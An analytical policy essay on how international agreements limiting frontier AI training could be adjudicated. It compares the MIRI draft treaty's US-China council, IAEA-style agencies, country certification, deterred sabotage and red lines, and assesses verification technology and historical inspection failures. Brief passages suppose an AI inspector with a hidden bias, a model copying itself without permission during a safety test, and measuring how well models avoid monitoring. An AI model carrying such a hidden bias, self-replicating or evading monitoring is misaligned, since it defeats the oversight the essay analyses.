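Suppose A and B are the two Council members. A notifies B, the Director-General and the Council that it suspects B of having an undeclared data centre. Article XI gives B 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. B replies that the building serves a cloud company's customers. A doesn't believe this and asks for a challenge inspection.

B refuses, so the request fails. Neither Article III, on voting, nor Article XI, on disputes, requires an accused member to step aside, so B can block the inspection, the finding and any penalty. The Council's two members in this case are the accuser and the accused, although MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator".

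If B did agree, it would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials from another party could search vehicles leaving the site during that time. B could not remove 35,000 chips in a day, but it could erase their logs. A and B would also both have to approve the inspection team.

Even this procedure would be slow compared with the violation. At the higher speed in the original example, B's chips perform about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the permitted limit of 10^24 in 20 hours. If B takes its full five days to explain and another day to let anyone in, the chips can do seven times the permitted amount by then. The undeclared building would again be the easier charge to prove, since it would hold about 2,000 times as many chips as anyone may keep unmonitored.

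When the Council is deadlocked, A can still act under Article XII without the Council's permission. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions, which can go as far as cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on the facility. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limit without permission is presumed to have that aim. A should try sanctions first, except in an emergency, and must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping.

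The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can penalise any that was unnecessary or disproportionate. But A could veto that review, just as B could veto the inspection. The other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression, yet if B said the bombing was not measured, nobody could settle the dispute.

Article XII forbids using these actions as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The Cyprus guarantee had a similar restriction but let Turkey decide for itself when to stop. The MIRI draft improves on that treaty by requiring an attack to end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped. But the attacking state could probably veto the certificate and so prolong its own attack.

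If State C, one of the thirty other parties, has the hidden data centre and both A and B want it closed, A and B can order an inspection, find a violation, make C give up its chips and recommend military action. C may join the debate only if they invite it, and it cannot appeal. It can delay them only by refusing to approve the inspectors. If C is a close ally of B, though, B can use its veto to protect C. If C accuses A or B, the accused state can keep inspectors out.

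A and B would therefore have something like the old American-Soviet commissions between themselves, but they would be joint judges and guarantors over everyone else. C might still sign, because the coalition would deny AI chips to states that stayed out. MIRI argues that the coalition could deter those states from racing ahead by controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access.

Article XII also covers states that never joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A treaty could not take away the Charter's protection from a state that has not joined the treaty.

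### Why the drafters moved away from a central agency

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025) still proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The team's earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how such a body might work. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The council could order a challenge inspection with eight votes, and nobody had a veto. A member that wanted to block an inspection would have needed seven others to withhold their votes.

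All parties would have funded this agency, with contributions set on a scale derived from the UN's. It would have kept information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would have given every party enough evidence to judge the matter. Under the later draft, only the United States and China receive the unfiltered evidence.

The commentaries on the two drafts argue that a smaller body requires less trust than a central agency, which governments may doubt would be independent of its most powerful members. The United States and China would insist on their own analysis anyway. A council with fewer members can also change the rules faster, and Scher and colleagues think decision-making power should reflect who leads in AI. They set deadlines in hours and days, hoping states would wait for a ruling before attacking, but they accept that no agreement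 can stop a state that feels threatened.

Scher and colleagues add that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. This is a good reason to require consensus for changing the limits, since the ban stays in force if the Council cannot agree to raise a threshold. But it is a poor reason to require consensus for judging compliance, since B can keep cheating if the Council cannot agree that B has cheated.

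The best defence of the veto is that the great powers might not sign without it. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy and insisted that no veto should protect violators. The Soviet Union refused because it expected America's friends to outvote it, and the plan failed. B would also worry about being outvoted on a 15-seat council if most of its members were close to A.

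MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. If A and B feared superintelligence as much as the allies feared Germany, they would have little reason to cheat. But the allies could see whether the others were fighting Germany, whereas a secret AI project can look like an ordinary data centre. The essay also cites the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to resist Japan. But in January 1941, more than four years before Japan surrendered, Nationalist troops attacked the communist New Fourth Army and killed or captured thousands of its soldiers.

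In the essay's scenario, one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other is less sure. The less certain government has more reason to keep a secret project as insurance, and the other knows this.

### Who decides when the limits can end?

The Council would also have to decide when the world was safe enough to raise the training limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed older weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending altogether. Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them.

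A council of scientists could rule on violations, but Finke expects governments to resist. They might weigh mass unemployment against the risk of extinction differently from the scientists, and would see a binding expert verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

A party can also leave before anyone rules against it. Under the MIRI draft, B would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters in that time, and it could still face Protective Actions. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre in about that time. Neither notice period would do much to stop a determined great power from leaving.

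Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so a great power's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation. The MIRI draft weakens that incentive, because a violator with a veto could block the formal finding that would hurt its reputation most.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of such an agency for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an International AI Agency alongside a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

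Under this model, a board of governments would rule on what the inspectors found. The IAEA board's votes on Iran show that such a board can reach a verdict even when Russia and China object. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak precedent for judging the strongest states, because the five nuclear powers it recognises open only the facilities they choose to inspection. Chemical weapons inspections are a better precedent, because inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles.

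The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. According to the Centre, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. That is between two and three per facility on average, so a 100-day training run could start and finish between visits unless instruments monitored the facility in the meantime.

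*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from both the IAEA's inspections and the WTO's binding dispute settlement. WTO panels consist of individual experts, unlike the IAEA's Board. But an AI agency that copied these panels would have to close the gap in appointments that lets the United States stall adverse rulings.

Governments could also develop advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at roughly human level. The partners could watch one another through their own staff, as Argentina and Brazil do in their joint nuclear agency. They would still need a way to find out whether a partner was running a second project at home.

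### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether each country's laws and regulators met agreed standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits aviation regulators. Other governments would ban imports of goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

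Governments may sometimes act on such standards, as the United States has in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators against ICAO standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

Certification would work fairly well if a company in B had trained an illegal model without the government's knowledge. The organisation could show that B's regulator had missed a huge data centre without proving what the chips had computed. Certification would be much less effective against a secret military project, since B could regulate its companies strictly and still run one. The penalties would also depend on trade, and stopping imports from the United States or China would cost most countries far more than Mexico's downgrade cost the Americans.

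### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence rather than an adjudicator. They expect a state that sees a rival seeking AI dominance to sabotage the project, covertly at first and, in the extreme, by attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that the threat of sabotage could deter such projects without a long treaty negotiation.

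Each state would find the facts, rule on them and act by itself, and the high stakes would lead it to act on weak evidence. Suppose state A expects to lose 100 if a secret project in state B succeeds, and 10 if it sabotages B and B retaliates. A would then sabotage B whenever it put the chance of such a project above 10 per cent. If A accurately put the chance at 11 per cent, it would sabotage B even though B would be innocent in 89 of 100 such cases.

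A trusted inspector could prevent most of these mistakes. If the inspector catches nine cheats in ten and never accuses the innocent, a clean report lowers A's estimate to

(0.11 × 0.1) / (0.11 × 0.1 + 0.89 × 1) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent, and A holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest clear rules of escalation and more openness about data centres to make sabotage by mistake less likely. The same calculation applies to Article XII of the MIRI draft, which lets each state decide what counts as credible evidence.

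Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches, which would let each power permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. These would be far safer than bombing. But if A lost only 1 instead of 10 by shutting down B's data centre, A would do it at a suspicion of just over 1 per cent.

### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines are uses or behaviours that nobody should allow, and the call's examples included AI in command of nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself without permission. Maria Ressa, now a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced the call at the United Nations. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

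The organisers suggested that the parties to a treaty create an independent body to oversee it, but did not work out who would sit on it. That body would have little existing law to apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention acquired no duty aimed at general-purpose AI models by doing so.

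An adjudicator ruling on red lines would have more discretion than one applying a compute threshold. Suppose a model in country B copies itself to another computer during a safety test. Country A might call this a violation, while B might say the test was meant to discover whether the model would do it. The adjudicator would have to decide what the rule meant as well as what had happened, and the losing country could accuse it of exceeding its mandate, as the United States accused the WTO's appeal judges.

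| Design | Who finds the facts | Who rules | Who acts | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Executive Council | The Technical Body and both powers' intelligence services | The United States and China, by consensus | Any party, by force as a last resort | Who rules when a Council member is accused? |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | The agency's inspectors | A board of governments | Member states or the Security Council | Would the strongest states join a body that could outvote them? |
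| Certification of countries | Auditors from an international organisation | The organisation | States that buy from or sell chips to the country | Would they cut off trade with the United States or China? |
| Threatened sabotage | Each state's intelligence services | Each state, for itself | Each state | How could an innocent state clear itself in time? |
| Red lines | Not settled | An independent body | Not settled | Who would sit on the body, and what would count as crossing a line? |

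## How much could technical proof settle without a judge?

Who appointed an adjudicator matters less when the adjudicator has less to decide. If instruments could show every party what B's chips had computed, nobody would need to trust a Director-General or count votes to settle that point. Researchers have spent several years designing such instruments, and a few now work on a small scale. They could settle some of A's accusations. Other accusations depend on what a rule means or how much risk is tolerable, and better instruments would not help much with those.

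### How the checks would work

B would start by declaring its large data centres and, in confidence, what the chips in them are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining verification into four questions. Did B do the work it declared? Did that work obey the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does B have chips it never declared?

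To check the declared work, inspectors need a record that B cannot rewrite later. Devices called network taps would copy the data passing between chips and reduce each piece to a hash, a short string of characters that no longer matches if anyone alters the original. Inspectors can keep the hashes without learning B's secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates this step from the later evaluation, which uses a random sample of the records.

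The inspectors then re-run the sample. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of this for customers of cloud companies. The checker starts from a recorded state of the model, repeats one block of the computation and compares the result with the record, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Checking a sample takes less computing than re-running everything. If B had falsified 1 per cent of its blocks, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false block.

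B won't let A's engineers handle its model, and A won't trust a re-run on B's own machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing private data. It could be in a neutral country.

Power sensors would help with the third question, because the declared jobs should account for all the work the chips did. Hidden chips are a different problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by what they require. National technical means need little or no access, others need the suspected state's approval, and the rest need rules on advanced hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that an agreement must name the types of chip to track.

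Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 99 per cent of violations at declared sites but only half of hidden data centres, B's chance of getting caught is about 50 per cent, and adding sensors at the declared sites would not change that.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to make the system harder to defeat. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human layers could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

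Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, divide mutual verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they consider complementary. Roughly, an inspector reading logs would belong to the first group, a re-run calculation to the second, and monitoring equipment built into a data centre to the third. They also examine how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". This probably matters as much as the equipment, because no instrument can test a promise as broad as developing AI responsibly.

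### What exists by late 2026

The most direct evidence on whether a chip has been training a model comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector trained only on permitted work caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier studies that Kimpson cites distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy.

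That result is impressive, but the test was very small. The model had 168 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the largest models have. The check also depends on an honest and complete initial recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a bad recording can make the monitor fail without anyone noticing, so A and B would both want to supervise the recording.

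Inspectors would also need a policy for false alarms. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, the 35,000 chips in B's building would produce about 4,000 an hour, though a single alarm is weak evidence of the true rate. A large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated ones. But someone has to decide how many simultaneous alarms justify an investigation, and A will want a lower threshold than B.

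Engineers are also building some of the other parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot system, which uses network taps on a rack of H200s to re-run computations. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of the hardware protections involved.

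Other components are still mainly designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that both sides could trust to record a cluster's traffic. Some researchers would go further and require every party's cryptographic approval before a large training run could start, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has a prototype.

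Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The pilots since then fit that timetable reasonably well, but none took place in a rival state's working data centre, where the operator might try much harder to evade verification than a test team would.

### Which disputes would remain?

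Even if all this equipment worked, it would settle some disputes much more fully than others.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What someone would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Did this chip train a model? | Its activity, from sensors and re-run samples | Very little, once the parties agree on an error rate |
| Did the run exceed 10^26 FLOP? | The operations in each stage | Which stages count towards the total |
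| Does B have an undeclared data centre? | The number and type of chips, once inspectors are inside | What to conclude if they cannot get in |
| Is this research prohibited? | The code, the data and the chip-hours | The purpose of the research |
| Is this model dangerous? | Its scores on agreed tests | Whether the tests capture the danger, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Was a refusal of access justified? | When B refused, and what it said | Whether the reason was good enough |

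Research is hard to classify because the same experiment can serve two purposes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing by type of work and disclose what share goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 when a company slows down. Suppose a company in B spends 15 per cent on work that everyone calls capabilities research, and another 10 per cent on making models explain their reasoning, which also helps them solve harder problems. Its total is 15 or 25 per cent, so whether it meets a limit of 20 depends on how the explanation work is classified. Dean and Larsen propose a way to draw the line, but somebody would have to apply it to experiments they had not foreseen.

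Full access does not guarantee agreement about what the evidence means. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore had to take the reasoning largely on trust, even though Anthropic had invited the evaluators in.

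A rule could remove some of the discretion in judging a state's refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Either would have helped in the dispute over B's building. But Iran said it could not admit inspectors under threat of attack, and under an automatic rule that reason would count no more than any other excuse. The parties could list the acceptable reasons in advance and limit how long each may delay an inspection, which would leave fewer cases to argue about.

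### Why a compute threshold leaves more to judgment each year

A compute threshold seems to need a judge less than any other proposed limit on AI, because inspectors only have to measure how much compute was used. But the threshold is a substitute for safety, which is harder to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but it uses training compute instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood.

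Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for a model's capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, the first stage of training, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute on later stages and on generating training data with other models, and regulations often don't count it.

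On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, and this makes the recommendation more credible.

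Suppose countries A and B agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. If B used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as those above the limit, perfect measurements would show that B had complied, but A would be as alarmed as if B had broken the limit.

In a forum post, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more, and that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He is right that a lower threshold might still work for a while, but someone has to keep lowering it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that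 takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. In a little over two and a half years, it would take 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft.

Lower thresholds also make hidden sites harder to find. At the speeds assumed earlier, 350 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 83 days while drawing about half a megawatt, a hundredth of the power that first drew A's attention. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a fixed level of capability from being reached indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to prepare defences.

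The parties could measure capability more directly, but they would have to agree on the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards by trial and feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

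Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability, how well it can avoid monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what governments fear, but they leave more to dispute. China would be unlikely to accept an American company's internal scale, and someone would have to choose and update the tests for any replacement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended using thresholds only to decide which models deserve a closer look. That seems the most durable use for them, but it leaves the verdict to whoever examines those models.

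### AI systems as inspectors

B's code and research notes would often help settle these harder questions, but B has good reason to keep them from A. An AI system could read them inside the mutually verified data centre, report "violation" or "no violation", and then be erased along with everything it had read. Baker and colleagues mention AI agents as possible testers and note that human testers would pose a greater risk to confidentiality.

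Ten thousand yes-or-no answers amount to 1,250 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph, which is far too little to steal a model. B would still want to approve the questions, since the answer to one well-chosen question could confirm that B uses a particular technique.

An article in Lawfare explains that cryptographic methods can prove to a party that the correct program ran on the correct data, while showing that party only the result. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, so the idea has support in both the United States and China. But these methods would prove only that the agreed AI system had read the agreed files, not that it had judged them fairly.

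If a company in country A trained the AI inspector, country B would suspect the model of a hidden bias toward finding B in violation, and nobody can yet rule that out by examining the model's parameters. A would have the same worry about a model from B. The two countries might choose a model from a third country and study its parameters and training data, but they would then have to trust its developer. Harack and colleagues devote an appendix to this "Who watches the watchers?" problem in privacy-preserving tests.

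Each side could instead bring its own AI inspector and have both read the same files. A could believe its own model if it cleared B, and B could believe its own model if it found a violation, much as Kydd's theory would predict. But the parties would need a rule for cases where the models disagreed. If a finding against B required both models, B's model could block it, which would recreate the veto in the MIRI draft. If one model were enough, A's model alone could produce a finding against B. A third model could break the tie, but A and B would have to agree on it, just as they would on the chair of an arbitration panel.

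They could also test a candidate AI inspector on secret cases with known answers. If it judged 300 cases without a mistake, its error rate on similar cases would probably be below 1 per cent. This would work well for questions such as whether a set of logs shows training, because the testers can know the truth, but those are the questions where other instruments already help most. Testing would be much less useful for deciding whether a research project is prohibited, because A and B would disagree about the correct answer.

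A one-word verdict would also be hard to defend to the thirty other parties. B could demand reasons, but a full explanation might expose the secrets the system was meant to protect. The hashes would at least let another AI system re-examine exactly the same files on appeal. If the parties also wanted reasons, a few human judges accepted by both A and B would have to read the disputed passages.

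## Which failures are most likely?

Even with judges whom both A and B trusted, the most likely failure would be a ruling that came too late. Sixteen past disputes give a rough idea of how that danger compares with others. In each, a state was suspected of breaking a rule, and an inspectorate, commission or court could have dealt with it. Four involved international inspectors (Iran twice, Syria's chemical attacks and Iraq). Four arose under American-Russian arms treaties (the Krasnoyarsk radar, the RS-24, the 9M729 and the end of New START inspections), and two under the Montreal Protocol (Russia's and China's CFCs). The other six went to courts or councils (Nicaragua, the South China Sea, the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, flight MH17 and two WTO cases about American tariffs).

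The sample is small, hand-picked and weighted towards famous disputes. Moscow was the accused in seven of the sixteen cases, and several cases were hard to classify. The sample also leaves out violations that no inspector caught. Wasil and colleagues describe one example, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which defectors exposed.

| Rank | Failure | How often it happened | Confidence in the rank |
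|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The verdict comes too late | 13 of 16 disputes brought no finding within a year from anyone but the accuser | High |
| 2 | The accused refuses access | 5 of 16, but 5 of the 6 that involved inspectors | Fairly high |
| 3 | Governments ignore a correct finding | 8 of 16, or 8 of the 11 that produced a finding | Fairly high |
| 4 | The accused or its ally blocks the finding | 6 of 16 | Moderate |
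| 5 | A party withdraws | 3 of 16 | Moderate |
| 6 | False alarms destroy trust | 0 of 16 | Low |
| 7 | A state or company captures the body | 1 of 16 | Low |
| 8 | The body loses its money or staff | 1 of 16 | Low |

The ranks follow the counts, with two exceptions. Refused access moves up from fourth to second because ten of the disputes involved no inspectors, but an AI agreement would need them. False alarms move up from last because AI instruments would run far more tests than any past inspectorate. One dispute can involve several failures, so the counts overlap.

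### How long a finding takes

*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) stresses how quickly the IAEA moved against North Korea. The first inspections ended in June 1992, and the plutonium did not match what North Korea had declared. The IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance about ten months later, on 1 April 1993.

AI companies can release many models in ten months. Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The table shows how many models the two companies would release at that pace before each investigation produced a finding. The dates for the two Iran investigations come from Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), and those for the Syrian town of Saraqib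 come from Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021).

| Case | First suspicion | Formal finding | Time taken | Flagship releases at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | June 1992 | April 1993 | 10 months | 16 |
| Iran, first investigation | 2002 | September 2005 | About 3 years | About 60 |
| Syria's suspected reactor | April 2008 | June 2011 | Just over 3 years | About 60 |
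| Chlorine attack on Saraqib | February 2018 | April 2021 | Just over 3 years | About 60 |
| Iran, second investigation | 2019 | June 2025 | About 6 years | About 115 |

These starting dates favor the inspectors, because many governments suspected North Korea before the first inspection, and Israel had bombed the Syrian building more than seven months before the United States told the IAEA about it.

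The comparison shows how out of date a verdict could be, although releasing a model is not a violation. The hosting company Vercel estimates that the models people use have a half-life of about six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). If a model's use halved every six weeks, less than 1 per cent of it would remain after ten months. An adjudicator might then order B to switch off a model that hardly anyone still used, while B kept the newer models it had built with what it learned.

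新智元 reports that ten large Chinese developers released at least 28 more flagship models in the same 265 days. The pace may also quicken, since companies increasingly use AI to build AI. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude could lead on its own rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

Better instruments would remove only part of the delay, because much of it was political. The IAEA's agreements with states oblige its Board to give an accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) adds that the Board tends to ask for more verification instead of ruling.

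Some of the delay occurred because no one had the authority to rule on who was responsible. The OPCW team with that authority did not begin work until sixteen months after the Saraqib attack. Its report on an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 appeared on 21 January 2026, more than nine years later (OPCW, 2026).

The International Court of Justice took less than three weeks to order Russia to stop its invasion of Ukraine. But the court already existed, and confirming the invasion required no inspections. An accusation about a training run would seldom be that easy to confirm.

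### Refusals, vetoes and exits

Iran, Iraq and Russia have all kept inspectors out. Syria did not cooperate with the team that investigated the Douma attack (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*). The Carnegie Endowment (2013) considers unjustified limits on inspectors among the most important signs that a state may be hiding something. In every recent case in which the IAEA found non-compliance (North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria), inspectors had earlier met such limits.

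However, that list includes only states that the IAEA found in violation, so it cannot show how often innocent states refuse. Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out from December 1998 to November 2002, although it had no stockpiles left to hide. In an AI dispute, B could also say that it was protecting a company's trade secrets, and this might well be true.

Governments ignored eight of the eleven findings. Two others led to compliance, and an appeal kept the remaining one from taking effect. One of the ignored findings, the 2005 finding against Iran, still led to sanctions. But the United States and China are large enough to withstand sanctions better than Iran, so findings are more likely to be ignored under an AI agreement.

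Governments can ignore a finding of compliance too. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran keeping its commitments, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The Trump administration objected that the deal was too narrow and did not cover Iran's missiles. If A decided a compute threshold was too narrow, a report that B was complying would not persuade A to stay in the agreement.

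The risk of a blocked finding depends mostly on the voting rule. Under the MIRI draft, this would be the most likely failure whenever the United States or China was accused. Majority voting reduces the risk, but a state's allies can still protect it.

In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and experimented with separating plutonium. According to Findlay, some American officials did not want an ally to be treated like Iran. The IAEA's Board passed no resolution, noting that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated. But in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's former head of safeguards, called the Board's actions towards Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistent.

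States withdrew in three of the sixteen disputes. The accused state withdrew in two, when the United States rejected the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction and when Russia suspended New START. In the third, the accuser left the INF Treaty. The threat of withdrawal can also lead to milder penalties. Findlay writes that the IAEA's Board has tended not to suspend violators' rights, partly because they might leave, as North Korea did.

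Loss of money or staff ranks last. The WTO's Appellate Body lost all its judges, but none of these bodies closed because its money ran out. A government that can veto a verdict has little reason to withhold money or staff from the people who prepare it. Governments would have more reason to do so if an adjudicator of AI agreements ruled by majority, so confidence in this ranking is low.

### How many alarms would be real?

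None of the eleven findings has turned out to be wrong, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. But an AI inspectorate would test many sites, and nearly all of them would probably be innocent, so even with a fairly accurate test, many of the sites it flagged could be innocent.

Suppose inspectors visit 200 sites a year and 1 per cent of them are in violation. The test catches 90 per cent of violations but also raises an alarm at 5 per cent of innocent sites. The 2 guilty sites then produce 1.8 true alarms a year on average, and the 198 innocent ones produce 9.9 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

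1.8 / (1.8 + 9.9) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 per cent. In five years the inspectors would raise about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones. If B then committed a real violation, it could point to all the innocent states that had faced the same charge.

A second test of every suspicious site would help a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it confirms 1.62 of the true alarms and about 0.5 of the false ones:

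1.62 / (1.62 + 0.495) ≈ 0.77.

About 77 per cent of the confirmed alarms are now real, and the inspectors make one false accusation every two years instead of ten a year. But they catch only 81 per cent of violations, down from 90 per cent.

Most of the improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms, about 5 false alarms a year remain, and only 25 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. A second power sensor might well make the same mistakes as the first, while interviews with the engineers probably would not. The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose would be useful because they are largely independent.

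Nuclear inspectors have long recognised this trade-off. In 1977 the IAEA's advisers proposed numerical goals for the chances of detection and of a false alarm, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency accepted these goals as provisional planning guidelines, not as requirements.

The same choice arises in classifying AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. This makes sense for a rule that every company knows in advance. But an international body that was equally willing to accuse governments wrongly would soon lose their trust.

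Measurement errors would also leave some cases undecided. Dean and Larsen argue that, with extra measures, auditors could keep the error in a company's reported use of computing to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat. If the company's use were within that margin of its limit, the auditors could not tell whether it had exceeded the limit.

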